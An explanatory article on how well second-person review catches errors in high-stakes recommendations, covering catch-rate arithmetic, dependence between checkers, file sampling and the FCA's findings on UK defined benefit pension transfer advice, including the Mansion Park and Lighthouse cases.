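# Second-person review of high-stakes recommendations: does it catch errors?

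## What a second-person review is and how to measure what it catches

In a second-person review, a qualified person examines someone else's recommendation. Organisations use it where a mistake could harm a person's health or lose them their savings or pension, and where that person can rarely judge the recommendation alone. For example, a second nurse confirms the dose of a medicine before a colleague gives it, and a second radiologist reads a mammogram. In the United Kingdom, a pension transfer specialist has to check advice on giving up a pension with guaranteed benefits. Laws or regulators require some of these checks, and firms and hospitals add others themselves.

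The person who makes a recommendation is its author, and the second reviewer is a qualified person other than the author who must examine it. What counts as an error depends on the field. A dose is wrong if it differs from the prescription. Financial advice is wrong if it is unsuitable, meaning that it does not fit the client's needs, circumstances and risk tolerance, as the advice rules require. Suitability involves judgement, so two competent advisers can recommend different products to the same client without either being wrong. Errors in advice are therefore harder to count than errors in doses, and any figure for how many errors a review catches depends on who decided what counted as an error.

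### When the reviewer looks, and what the reviewer has seen

A check before issue is a review that ends before the recommendation reaches the client or takes effect. The reviewer can still stop a wrong recommendation or send it back, so only this kind of review can prevent an error from doing any harm. It also delays all the correct recommendations.

A file review comes later and examines the records of advice already given, usually for a sample of cases. If the advice was wrong, the firm may be able to compensate the client, but by then the client has acted on it. File reviews are useful here mostly for estimating how much wrong advice got past the check before issue. The file reviewer works from records made at the time and may already know how the investment turned out, which the original reviewer could not.

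In a blind check, the reviewer works out an answer without seeing the author's. Most checks made before a recommendation is issued are not blind, because the reviewer receives the finished recommendation and the author's reasons. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a blog post from a consultancy that studies human error in chemical plants and hospitals, calls this a primed check. In its example, a nurse asks a colleague, "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" The colleague now expects those words on the label and may read them there even if it says something else. The post also distinguishes concurrent checks, in which two people look at the same time, from sequential checks, in which the reviewer comes to the work fresh after some time. Either kind can be blind or primed.

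Blind review takes more work because somebody has to repeat the task and, when the two answers differ, somebody has to settle which is right or whether both are acceptable. It also does not make the two people fully independent. Two advisers who never speak but work from the same questionnaire will both go wrong if the client filled it in wrongly.

What the reviewer does varies just as much, from initialling the bottom of a page to having to write down a figure read from the source document, which is hard to do without looking at the document. The same blog post recommends this active checking, and advises involving the reviewer during the work instead of at the end, when only a signature is missing. Two organisations can therefore both report that a qualified person reviewed every case when their reviewers did quite different amounts of work.

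### Catch rate, false objections and remaining errors

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations reaching a reviewer that the reviewer stops or gets corrected. If advisers send a reviewer 1,000 recommendations, 200 of which are wrong, and the reviewer catches 120 of those, the catch rate is 60%. The 800 sound recommendations don't affect the calculation.

The remaining error rate is the share of recommendations still wrong after review, and it depends on what the firm does with the 120 recommendations the reviewer rejected. If the advisers correct them, 1,000 recommendations go out and 80 are wrong, which is 8%. If the firm withdraws them, only 880 go out and the same 80 are wrong, which is 9.1%. The reviewer was equally good in both cases and the same 80 clients got bad advice, so the remaining error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what happened to the rejected recommendations.

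An objection counts as a catch only if it keeps wrong advice from reaching the client. If advisers respond to 12 of the 120 objections with a new version that is also wrong, 92 clients receive wrong advice and the catch rate is 54% (108 of 200 errors).

Reviewers also make false objections, meaning that they reject sound recommendations or have them changed. Suppose the reviewer in the example objects to 5% of the 800 sound recommendations, or 40. If the firm withdraws everything the reviewer rejects, 840 recommendations go out, and the 80 wrong ones make up 9.5% of them. No additional client has received bad advice, but 40 clients have lost suitable advice. If the advisers rewrite all the rejected recommendations instead, and every new version is suitable, the error rate stays at 8% and the false objections only take up time. But if 10 of the 40 sound recommendations become unsuitable when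 rewritten, the reviewer has added 10 errors, and the error rate rises to 9%.

The same sums work for any starting point. Write *e* for the share of recommendations that are wrong when they reach the reviewer, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the share of sound recommendations that draw a false objection. If advisers successfully correct whatever the reviewer rejects, the remaining error rate is

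*e*(1 − *c*).

If the firm withdraws whatever the reviewer rejects, it is

*e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*).

The share of objections that are justified depends heavily on *e*, the share of recommendations that are wrong, which the reviewer does not control. In the example, 40 of the 160 objections are false, so three in four are justified. If the same reviewer worked just as accurately in an office where only 20 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, they would catch 12 of those and object to 49 of the 980 sound ones, so about four objections in five would be unfounded. Advisers in that office would learn that most objections are unfounded, and they might start to argue their way past the justified ones as well.

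A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, so the catch rate needs to be reported with the rate of false objections. The catch rate also doesn't show how review changes the advisers' own work. Advisers may take more care and make fewer errors if they know a colleague will read their work, or they may take less care if they expect the colleague to catch their mistakes. Only a comparison of error rates with and without the review would show either effect.

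### Approval rates and agreement rates

Firms usually know how many recommendations their reviewers approved, because approvals are recorded. But the approval rate is a poor guide to the catch rate. The reviewer in the example approves 840 of 1,000 recommendations, and so would a colleague who rejected 160 at random without opening a file.

| Of 1,000 recommendations, 200 wrong | Reviewer who reads the files | Reviewer who rejects at random |
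|---|---|---|
| Approved | 840 | 840 |
| Wrong and caught | 120 | 32 |
| Sound but rejected | 40 | 128 |
| Wrong and approved | 80 | 168 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 16% |

An approval rate of 99% is just as ambiguous. It could mean that 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong and the reviewer catches all of them, or that 200 are wrong and the reviewer catches only 10 (5%).

Agreement rates have the same defect, though they look more scientific. Suppose two reviewers judge all 1,000 recommendations blind and make independent mistakes, each with a catch rate of 60% and a false-objection rate of 5%. They agree on 52% of the wrong recommendations (both catch the error in 36% of cases and both miss it in 16%) and on 90.5% of the sound ones. Overall, they agree on about 828 recommendations, or 83%. Two reviewers who approve everything unread agree on 100%. High agreement shows that two people reach similar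 verdicts, perhaps because they share a skill, a habit or a blind spot.

### Why two checks seldom multiply

If each reviewer misses 40% of errors and their misses are independent, two reviewers would both miss 40% of 40%, or 16%. In the example, that would leave 32 of the original 200 wrong recommendations, and a third reviewer would reduce the number to about 13. Misses are independent if reviewer B is just as likely to miss an error that reviewer A missed as one that A caught.

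Some errors can't be detected from the file alone. A client may have forgotten to mention a debt, or an adviser may have recorded a cautious investor as an adventurous one, and the recommendation follows sensibly from the wrong facts. Suppose 50 of the 200 errors are of this sort, and each reviewer catches 80% of the other 150. Each reviewer then catches 120 errors, the same 60% catch rate as before. Together they miss all 50 of the hidden errors and 20% of 20% of the other 150, which is 6. They therefore miss 56 of the 200, or 28%, compared with 16% if their misses were independent.

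Reviewer B therefore catches only 24 (30%) of the 80 errors that A missed, though the same skill and effort would have caught 60% of the original 200. Adding a third reviewer lowers the joint miss rate from 28% to 25.6%, and more readers of the same file cannot lower it below 25%. A telephone call to the client might catch more errors than another reader would.

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear power plant accidents ran into this problem decades ago. When one operator sets a valve and a colleague checks it, multiplying their two small probabilities of failure gives a number too small for anyone with control-room experience to believe. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, gave analysts a way to allow for dependence, meaning that failure on one task changes the chance of failure on the next. The handbook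 defines five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, each with a formula for the probability that a task fails given that the previous one failed. In these formulas, *k* is the probability that the task would fail if the two were independent. The table applies the formulas to two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors, so *k* is 0.40.

| Dependence | Chance that B misses, given that A missed | With *k* = 0.40 | Both miss |
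|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 40% | 16% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 43% | 17% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 49% | 19% |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 70% | 28% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 40% |

Under high dependence, the chance that Reviewer B misses an error that Reviewer A missed is (1 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.70. A misses 40% of errors and B misses 70% of those, so together they miss 0.40 × 0.70 = 28% of all errors. Both the 70% and the 28% match the case of the hidden errors. So a file that conceals a quarter of the errors is enough to produce what the handbook calls high dependence, even when both reviewers are diligent and never meet.

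All three intermediate formulas start from *k* and move part of the way towards certain failure: one twentieth of the distance for low dependence, one seventh for moderate and one half for high. The effect is largest when the checkers rarely miss errors. Two checkers who each miss 1 error in 100 would together miss only 1 in 10,000 if they were independent. Under high dependence, the chance that B misses what A missed is 0.505, so together they miss about 1 in 200, fifty times as many. A firm that multiplies its reviewers' miss rates will therefore underestimate their joint miss rate by a larger factor if the reviewers are excellent than if they are mediocre.

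The fractions themselves have little behind them. Swain and Guttmann called them interim values. They had tried a logarithmic scale, which gave joint failure rates too low to believe, and an even division into quarters, which made low dependence look far too different from none. They settled on values that seemed realistic to them, and told analysts to use real data in place of the model wherever such data existed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, report that analysts have gone on using the equations unchanged for more than four decades. (THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the handbook's method.)

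Yang and Park worked backwards from observed failures to estimate the fraction. They used records of student operators who had taken a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power, and counted how often an operator who failed at one action also failed at a later one. Across the eight pairs of actions listed, the estimated fraction ranges from about 20% to 100%, well above the handbook's value of 5% for low dependence. However, the counts are very small. The 20% estimate comes from five operators who failed at the earlier action, one of whom also failed at the later one, and every listed pair had at least one operator who failed at both. The same person also performed both actions while working through a procedure, and nobody checked anyone else's work. The results are a reason to doubt that 5% is a safe assumption, but they do not supply a better number for second-person review.

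According to Swain and Guttmann's handbook, dependence rises when two tasks are close together in space and time, and when the people involved are similar in status, training and responsibility. Swain and Guttmann thought complete dependence between two people was unusual, but zero dependence even more so. An analyst in doubt between two levels of dependence should choose the higher one, and should be suspicious of any calculation that makes it almost impossible for a worker and a checker both to fail.

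Their illustration is a tax return. A customer brings a firm of tax preparers an incorrect but believable record of expenses. The firm has no means of testing the record, so it won't catch the error, however good its arithmetic. If the customer had also worked out the return separately at home, the two calculations would be independent, and comparing them would reveal most slips. If someone prepares a return alone and then adds up the same column in the same direction, the second calculation is highly dependent on the first. Adding from the bottom up is better, though they may still misread a 3 as an 8 both times. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic practically independent, but the same reader will probably misread an ambiguous instruction on the form in the same way again. A review can be independent for one kind of error and worthless for another, which is a good reason to ask which errors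 any catch rate covers.

In May 2021 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a newer model that expands on older ones. The older models judge dependence by what two actions have in common. With the newer one, an analyst also works out how the first failure changes the situation in which the next person acts, and which particular mental failures and working conditions that change affects. This approach suits reviews of advice, because the reviewer reads the author's mistake in a tidy document with a plausible argument for it.

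### When people rely on one another

Hidden facts produce dependence between people even when both are trying hard. Other causes of dependence reduce effort and attention. Social loafing, which psychologists have tested in the laboratory, means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less answerable for the result because others are answerable too. An adviser who counts on the reviewer and a reviewer who trusts the adviser may both fail to examine the recommendation properly.

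*Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* includes a story from industry about a step that kept going wrong. Managers added a third check and kept adding more until there were seven, all done together by a group whose members probably each assumed that someone else was looking. The teller concedes that the number may grow with each telling, so the story isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates how checks can fail when people rely on each other to do them.

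Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine missed. It matters when software drafts the recommendation or screens it first. Researchers have measured it in experiments with people who review AI output.

The remedy depends on whether the reviewer lacked effort or information. Clearer responsibility, a blind check or a reviewer from another office may restore effort, but none of them will add missing information, such as an omitted debt, to the file.

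### What a sample of files can show

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many errors the reviewer missed, but nobody noticed those errors at the time. The usual way to find them is to have somebody re-examine recommendations that the reviewer approved.

The meaning of a review's result depends on how the examiner picks the files. In a random sample, every file has the same chance of selection, so the share of wrong files is a fair estimate of the share in the whole firm. In a targeted sample, the examiner picks files where errors seem likely, such as those involving large transfers, elderly clients or advisers with complaints against them. If a tenth of a firm's files carry such a warning sign, and 30% of those and 5% of the rest are wrong, then 7.5% of the firm's advice is wrong overall, but an examiner who samples only flagged files will find an error rate of about 30%. Targeting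 is the right way to find clients who need help, but not to estimate the firm's overall error rate. An examiner can do both by sampling flagged and unflagged files separately at random and weighting the results by the size of each group.

A random sample gives only an estimate of the true error rate, and a confidence interval shows how precise that estimate is. If many samples were drawn and a 95% interval calculated from each, about 95% of those intervals would include the true rate. If 8 of 100 randomly chosen files are wrong, the estimate is 8%, and the interval runs from about 4% to about 15%. If 80 of 1,000 are wrong, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 6.5% and just under 10%. The interval accounts only for chance in which files are sampled, not for an examiner's mistakes in judging them.

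Finding no errors in a sample does not rule out errors in the rest of the files. If 5% of a firm's files are wrong, the chance that 60 random ones are all sound is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%. When a sample contains no errors, the upper end of the 95% interval is approximately 3 divided by the number of files, which is known as the rule of three. For 60 files, that is 3/60, or 5%. A firm that issues 10,000 recommendations a year could therefore have a clean sample of 60 and still send wrong advice to nearly 500 clients. Similarly, a reviewer who catches all of 60 known errors has shown a catch rate of at least about 95%, but not necessarily 100%.

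In the example of 1,000 recommendations, ignoring false objections, the reviewer has caught 120 errors and approved 880 files. An examiner draws 100 of the 880 at random and finds 9 wrong, which implies about 79 missed errors in all and a catch rate of 120 out of 199, or 60%. This estimate is almost exactly right, but its interval is wide. The sample is compatible with about 42 to 143 missed errors, and so with a catch rate from 46% to 74%. The estimate's precision depends on how many wrong files the examiner finds, and in a well-run office that number will be small.

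A worse problem arises if the examiner sees only the file. Of the 80 errors that the reviewer missed, 50 could not be detected from the paperwork. A perfect examiner of all 880 files would find the other 30 and conclude that the reviewer had caught 120 of 150 errors, a catch rate of 80% when the true rate is 60%. A bigger sample would not help, because neither the examiner nor the reviewer can detect such errors from the file. Only information from outside the file can reveal them, such as an interview with the client or a visit by somebody whose true circumstances the examiner knows.

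Sometimes the examiner can tell that a file lacks the facts needed to judge whether the advice was suitable. This is called an information gap. Suppose that of 100 sampled files, 60 are suitable, 10 are unsuitable and 30 have gaps. Counting only the proven failures gives an error rate of 10%. Excluding the files with gaps gives 10 in 70, or 14%. Counting every gap as a failure gives 40%. All three are fair readings of the same sample, but quoting only one can make the firm look careful or reckless.

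One way to avoid depending on an examiner's judgement of missed errors is to plant known errors among real files and count how many the reviewer finds. The tester then knows the exact number planted, but they are only errors the tester thought of, and they can usually be found by reading the file. People may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* describes a senior nurse who did everything by the book while the writer watched. Returning from lunch, the writer saw her wave away a colleague who had asked for a second check.

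The alternative is to have two reviewers read the same files without seeing each other's findings, then compare what they found. If A and B each find 120 errors and 72 of them are the same, B has found 60% of A's errors, which suggests that B finds 60% of all errors and that there are 200. This works if A and B miss errors independently of each other. Suppose instead that neither can detect 50 of the 200 errors. If each still finds 120, 96 of them are now the same, and the calculation gives a catch rate of 80% and a total of 150, which leaves out those 50 errors.

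## Pension transfer advice in the United Kingdom: the specialist's check

A defined benefit pension pays a guaranteed income for life, based on the member's salary and years of service. The income usually rises each year with inflation, and part of it may go to the member's partner after the member dies. The employer has to cover the cost if the scheme's investments do badly or its members live longer than expected.

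A member who transfers out exchanges this income for a lump sum, called the transfer value, which they usually invest through a personal pension. The member then carries the risks that the investments do badly and that the money runs out. Transferring can still be sensible for someone who has enough other income and wants something only a transfer can provide, but few people are in that position.

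Demand grew after April 2015, when the government gave people more freedom over how they draw money from investment-based pensions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial advice in the UK, estimated that 100,000 people a year were leaving defined benefit schemes and taking £20 billion to £30 billion with them. According to the FCA's *Improving the quality of pension transfer advice* (2018), most people would do best to stay. By law, anyone whose benefits are worth more than £30,000 must take advice before transferring. The scheme's trustees check that the member has taken advice but do not judge its quality. A member whose adviser recommended staying may still leave.

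### "Given or checked"

The FCA's conduct rules, in *COBS 19.1 Pension transfers, conversions, and opt-outs*, require a firm to make sure that transfer advice "is given or checked by a pension transfer specialist". A specialist has passed the required exams and is employed by a firm to give or check such advice. The only exception is for pensions whose sole guarantee is a fixed rate for turning savings into an income.

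When a specialist checks a colleague's advice, the FCA's guidance sets out three steps:

1. The specialist checks that the advice is complete, and checks all of it.
2. The specialist confirms that the recommendation is suitable for the client.
3. The specialist agrees to the advice in writing before the client receives it.

The specialist checks the advice before it is issued, and the check is not blind. The second step requires the most judgement. The firm should start by assuming that a transfer is unsuitable, and should conclude otherwise only if evidence gathered at the time clearly shows that a transfer is in the client's best interests. That evidence should cover the income the client realistically needs in retirement, how they feel about giving up a guarantee, whether they might spend the money in an unplanned way, and whether they could get what they want without transferring.

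A specialist can complete all three steps from papers the adviser put together, without contacting the client, so a debt that the client forgot to mention stays hidden. A binding rule requires a specialist to give or check the advice, but the three steps are only guidance on what firms should do. The FCA announced the guidance in March 2018 and it took effect that April, after advisers had given most of the advice discussed below.

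The rule requires a specialist either to give the advice or to check it, so a firm whose advisers are all specialists can comply without anyone reading a colleague's file. In 2018 the FCA explained that it let non-specialists advise, subject to a check, so that enough advice would remain available. The check therefore makes up for a qualification that the adviser lacks.

Some firms had very little second-person review. The FCA (2023) found that Mark Abley of County Capital Wealth Management in County Durham was a qualified specialist and also held the compliance oversight role. i-law reported that the firm advised 575 of its 595 transfer clients to leave their schemes, and that 56% of a representative sample of cases failed to meet the regulator's standards. According to the FCA (2024), Paul Adams, the partner responsible for compliance at Vintage Investment Services, never checked his fellow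 partner's transfer advice and did not ensure that anyone routinely checked his own. Frost reported in *FCA bans and fines two over pensions transfer advice* that Vintage told 97% of its defined benefit clients to transfer.

### What the FCA found in the files

The FCA published the results of several file reviews of transfer advice in *Our work on Defined Benefit Pension Transfers* (October 2017), *Key findings on our recent work on pension transfer advice* (December 2018) and *Defined Benefit (DB) transfers* (June 2020). The first two label files with an information gap "unclear", and the third labels them "material information gaps".

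| Published | Files | Suitable | Unsuitable | Information gap | How the FCA chose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 88 | 47% | 17% | 36% | Recommendations to transfer; the FCA sampled files at 13 firms after studying data from 22 |
| December 2018 | 154 | 48% | 29% | 23% | 18 firms out of 45, with a focus on the most active and on tip-offs |
| June 2020 | 377 | 55% | 17% | 28% | 55 firms, chosen from 85 mostly very active ones as likelier to give unsuitable advice |
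| June 2020, British Steel | 192 | 21% | 47% | 32% | Members of one scheme, including files the FCA read for enforcement cases |

The British Steel files may overlap with those in the other rows, and their results depend heavily on which files were selected. In October 2018 the FCA reported that 51% of the British Steel advice it had reviewed was suitable. The share fell to 21% in a larger set that included files from firms under investigation.

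The FCA has also published two different sets of results for its earliest work. In October 2017 and June 2020 it reported results for the 88 files as 47% suitable, 17% unsuitable and 36% unclear. But in December 2018 it reported the results of its "previous phases" as 49% suitable, 33% unsuitable and 18% unclear. The FCA did not explain the difference.

The December 2018 figures may differ because they include the first British Steel files. Since 32 of the original 88 files were unclear, the FCA would have had to add at least 85 files, almost none of them unclear, to bring the unclear share down to 18%. Alternatively, assessors may have reviewed the same 88 files again and changed their minds about some. A split of 43 suitable, 29 unsuitable and 16 unclear would produce exactly the December percentages, though it is odd that the FCA then went back to the old figures in 2020.

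The line between unsuitable and unclear leaves room for judgement. Under the FCA's *Instructions for Defined Benefit Advice Assessment Tool (DBAAT)*, an assessor cannot rate a file suitable if necessary information is missing, but can rate it unsuitable if the rest of the file shows that the advice probably was. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree on whether the same incomplete file is unsuitable or unclear, so the suitable share is the most reliable number in each row.

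A few firms can also change the overall result. In the December 2018 review, 32 of the 154 files came from four firms that afterwards gave up or restricted their permission to advise, and only one of those 32 was suitable. Without these firms, 73 of 122 files were suitable, or about 60%. The FCA blamed systematic flaws in the four firms' advice process or business model. Unsuitable files tend to cluster within firms, so 154 files from 18 firms provide less information than 154 files from 154 firms would. The 60% is no better an estimate for the whole market, because it excludes the worst firms after their results were known.

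### Whether the file reviews measure the check

The FCA picked firms that it had reason to worry about, and it warned in 2018 that its results did not represent the whole market. The reviews therefore don't support any estimate of how much bad advice the specialist's check catches.

It also did not report separately on advice that specialists gave and advice they checked for another adviser. It probably could have, at least for files assessed with the current tool, because assessors using it record whether the adviser was the specialist and, if not, who was. The published results mix files that two people had read with files that perhaps only one had.

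All transfer advice has to involve a specialist, so the reviews have no unchecked group for comparison and cannot show how much worse the advice would have been without one. They also cover only advice that reached the client, which excludes anything a reviewer stopped. Suppose a second reviewer had read every draft behind the 154 files. A remaining error rate of 29% could mean that 29 in every 100 drafts were unsuitable and the reviewer caught none, or equally that 58 in every 100 were unsuitable and the reviewer had half of them corrected.

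These samples can reveal very few false objections, because the FCA mostly requested files in which the adviser recommended a transfer. It did see some cases in 2018 in which a firm told the client to stay in their existing scheme although a transfer would have been suitable.

The information gaps are more revealing about the specialist's check, because a second reviewer can see without talking to anyone whether a file contains the client's expected spending in retirement. In 2020, 28% of files had gaps serious enough to prevent a judgement on suitability, most often about the client's income and spending in retirement or about what they wanted from their pension. Some firms may have collected the information and failed to send it to the FCA. Otherwise, either nobody but the adviser had checked these files, or somebody had checked them and let them through incomplete.

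The 2020 results allow a rough comparison of advice before and after the three-step guidance took effect in 2018. Of the advice from 2017, 47% was suitable, compared with 60% of the advice from 2018. The guidance may have helped, but at about the same time the FCA changed other rules, criticised firms in writing and persuaded some to leave the market, and the rush of British Steel members was mostly over. Of the advice from 2015, 73% was suitable, though only 22 files were that old.

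The FCA has repeatedly compared transfer advice with general advice on pensions and investments, about 90% of which was suitable. That figure comes from its 2017 *Assessing Suitability Review*, which covered 1,142 pieces of advice from 656 firms. Overall, 93.1% were suitable, 4.3% unsuitable and 2.5% unclear. The suitable share was 90% for advice on building up a pension and 91% for advice on retirement income.

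The FCA designed that sample to represent the whole sector, so part of the difference reflects the targeting of the transfer reviews. Transfers are also harder to get right, and the adviser has to overcome a presumption against them. It is more likely that the FCA requires specialists where bad advice was already common than that requiring a specialist makes advice worse. I would not expect targeting alone to account for 40 percentage points, but the comparison doesn't show what the check contributes.

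The FCA's most encouraging remark came in December 2018, when it said that senior managers at some firms had recognised how risky transfers were and added controls, such as involving compliance staff more throughout the advice process. It said these firms found problems earlier and gave suitable advice more often, but it didn't publish the number of firms or the size of the difference. Managers who take risk seriously probably also hire better advisers and turn away more clients, which could explain some of the difference. And because compliance staff were involved throughout, the remark is weak support for a single check at the end.

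### Mansion Park: one specialist and 328 files

The FCA publishes a final notice when it disciplines a firm or an adviser, and some of these notices describe a specialist's check in detail. The fullest account is in the *Final Notice* (2023) on Andrew Allen, a director of Mansion Park, an advice firm in Leicestershire where nineteen advisers gave transfer advice. As business grew, the firm noticed that its compliance team had no specialists, so it began to require one of its five specialists to sign off every file before the client received the advice. The firm required this even when the adviser was also a specialist, which went beyond the rule.

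Allen had qualified as a specialist in 2002. Between June 2015 and December 2017, he checked the advice for 328 of the firm's 400 transfer clients. He received the whole file, including the adviser's meeting notes, the client's details, a comparison of the two pensions and the draft report. He marked on a standard form whether the adviser had verified the client's information and justified the recommendation. Specialists who wanted more information asked the adviser and did not contact the client themselves. The file then went to the compliance team.

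All 328 clients who completed the process with Allen as second reviewer received advice to transfer. He may not have accepted every first draft, because specialists could send a file back for more work.

The FCA visited in December 2017 and then assessed 21 files, of which Allen had checked 18. It judged the transfer advice unsuitable in 12 and could not judge it in another 3 because of information gaps. If the FCA drew the files at random, which it does not claim, the 95% interval for the unsuitable share runs from about 44% to about 84%. The sample is too small to show precisely how many errors remained in his 328 files, but the rate was very probably high.

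A reviewer could have found most of these errors in the file. Necessary information was missing from 15 of the 18 files: the 12 with unsuitable advice and the 3 that the FCA could not assess. A reviewer who only returned incomplete files would have stopped all 15, at least until the adviser filled the gaps. In five of the unsuitable cases, the firm's own comparison of the pensions did not support the recommended transfer. One client's letter stated that they were prepared to take more risk for a higher pension, and then that they had agreed they were a low-risk investor.

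Another client was 55, had no savings and described their disposable income as limited. They wanted a lump sum for home repairs, and to invest the rest and leave as much as possible to their family. Nobody had worked out how much the client would need to live on in retirement, but Allen passed the file. The FCA concluded that he had not challenged advisers enough, and attributed this to a serious lack of competence. It found no sign of recklessness or concealment.

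The adviser in that case appears to have been Keith Dickinson, since the FCA's *Final Notice* (2023) on him describes a client with the same circumstances. Dickinson was also a specialist, so the rule did not require anyone to check his work. He wrote 7 of the 21 sampled files, and the FCA found unsuitable advice in 6 and an information gap in the seventh. Allen had checked all but 3 of the 21, so Allen must have checked at least 4 of Dickinson's. In those cases, two qualified specialists approved a transfer that the FCA found either unsuitable or impossible to assess.

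Dickinson first told the FCA he had not known that he should start by assuming a transfer was unsuitable. He later claimed that he had known, but that the firm's process gave great weight to what the client wanted. He also said he would have relied on the compliance team to tell him about the FCA's rules. That team had no specialists, and it received each file after a specialist had approved it. This looks like diffusion of responsibility, although an adviser's statements under investigation are not good evidence of what he thought at the time.

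Money may have played a part too. Clients paid only if the adviser recommended a transfer and it went ahead. The typical fee was then 2% to 3% of the transfer value, which averaged about £268,000. Dickinson received £732,354 from transfers by 135 clients, or about £5,400 per client. Allen received £2,060 for his checks, roughly £6 a file. That is too little either to have tempted him to approve bad advice or to pay for a close reading of a long file. However, he was also a director of the firm, which earned nothing when a reviewer persuaded an adviser to change the recommendation to "stay".

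In August 2017 an outside reviewer called the firm's process "basically sound and robust" after looking at two files, one of which it could not rate for lack of information. In October the compliance team became worried about Dickinson and sent out six of his files for review, all of which Allen had passed. All six came back as unclear.

From May 2016, Mansion Park also required advisers who were not specialists to discuss each case with one after the first client meeting. Allen met advisers individually and guided them on how to take a case from start to finish. Early involvement can prevent mistakes, but a reviewer who has helped shape a case is less likely to look at it afresh when it comes back for approval.

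### Lighthouse: two specialists on every file

Many of the best-documented cases concern the British Steel Pension Scheme, which had about 125,000 members and £15 billion in assets. In 2017 the scheme separated from the companies that supported it. Members had until 22 December to choose between a new, less generous scheme and the Pension Protection Fund, which pays reduced pensions when an employer fails. To transfer out instead, they had to send in their papers by 16 February 2018. Many members distrusted their employer and had never thought much about their pensions.

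Lighthouse Advisory Services had two advisers working partly at the steelworks in Scunthorpe. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2023) on the firm describes a check that looks stronger than Mansion Park's. An adviser, not always a specialist, met the client and gathered the facts. A specialist then had to verify those facts with the client before drafting the recommendation. A second specialist, in the parent group's compliance team, then read every file and graded it from A to D. Advice graded A was very likely to be suitable and could go out, while advice graded D was probably unsuitable and the adviser could not resubmit the file.

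The number of clients rose from 115 in the last eight months of 2015 to 645 in 2017. Lighthouse brought in specialists from an outside consultancy so that its own reviewers would not be overwhelmed. The FCA credited Lighthouse for this and for employing qualified people.

Even so, much unsuitable advice got through. In December 2020 the FCA made the firm appoint an independent reviewer, who examined the British Steel advice and a representative sample of the rest. The reviewer judged 156 of 373 recommendations to transfer (42%) unsuitable. The share was 53% for British Steel members and 28% for other clients. British Steel members were heavily overrepresented in the review, since only 262 of the firm's 1,567 transfer clients belonged to that group. If each group's rate held for all its clients, the firm's overall error rate would be around 32%.

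That figure estimates the error rate remaining after two specialists, not the share of errors the check caught. The compliance team may have stopped many unsuitable drafts, but it missed enough that about one client in three still received unsuitable advice.

The FCA explains that the firm gave too much weight to the benefits of transferring, and that the file check did nothing to correct this. Of the 108 British Steel members who received unsuitable advice, 73 depended on the pension for income or would come to depend on it. In 68 cases the client wanted to retire early but could have met their objectives without leaving the scheme. If the adviser and reviewer both believe that a client's wish for flexibility justifies a transfer, the reviewer will approve the adviser's mistake however carefully they read the file. The two failures are then highly dependent, in the terms of Swain and Guttmann's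 handbook.

The FCA's reviewers had also missed the problem. In December 2017 they examined five of the firm's British Steel files, found all five suitable and told the firm so by telephone. Senior managers were reassured by this and by a separate review by a consultancy. If 53% of such advice was unsuitable, the chance of drawing five suitable files at random was about 2%. The FCA may have been unlucky, the five files may not have been typical, or it may have judged them less strictly than later reviewers did. In any case, five files were too few to justify reassurance. When the FCA looked at 17 files in 2019, it found 5 unsuitable, all from British Steel members.

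Final notices are a biased source because the FCA writes them about people and firms that failed. A firm whose specialists reliably stopped bad advice would not appear in one. Lighthouse and Mansion Park show that a large share of errors can remain even when a qualified specialist checks every file before the advice is issued, but not how often that happens.

### Transfers with two advisers

Many transfers involve two advisers, but neither necessarily checks the other's work. Firms that lack permission to advise on transfers often introduce their clients to a specialist firm. The specialist advises on leaving the scheme, and the original adviser recommends where to invest the money.

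In 2017 the FCA found that some specialist firms recommended a transfer without knowing where the money would go. Others routinely based their comparison on a "default" fund they knew the client would not use. Without the real charges and likely returns, nobody could compare the two pensions properly. In some cases the introducing firm also passed on too little about the client's needs, and unsuitable advice followed. Of the same 88 files, only 35% had a suitable recommendation for the product and fund. By December 2018 the specialist firms the FCA reviewed had largely fixed these problems.

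Since October 2018, the FCA's guidance has been that the two advisers should work together to collect enough information for both parts of the advice. They should also explore the client's attitude to both investment risk and the loss of the guarantee. This prevents each adviser from assuming that the other has asked, but it does not make them independent, since both work from the same facts.

Firms disagreed about the arrangement when the FCA consulted them. Some thought two advisers served clients better. Others wanted the specialist to have sole responsibility, and complained that using two firms confused clients and cost them more. The FCA kept the arrangement but told firms to make each adviser's role and fees clear to the client, according to *Improving the quality of pension transfer advice* by the law firm Burges Salmon.

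One complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between clients and financial firms, shows how little a specialist may do. A steelworker, Mr W, found an unauthorised Irish business online, which sent him to a specialist at a British firm called Pennymatters. Pennymatters made no recommendation and had no direct contact with him, but it signed a form declaring that he had taken the legally required advice, and he ended up with a pension in Malta. The Ombudsman held that Pennymatters had "knowingly helped" the Irish business get around the law, and that Mr W should have been told to stay in his existing pension because of his age and attitude to risk. *Pension transfer specialists warned against circumventing UK legislation* describes the case and was published by Clarke Willmott, the law firm that represented Mr W.

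The scheme's trustees needed only the signed form as evidence of advice, and a form signed without real advice looked the same as any other. A record of a specialist's signature shows even less than an approval rate does.

### Redress and the rules up to 2026

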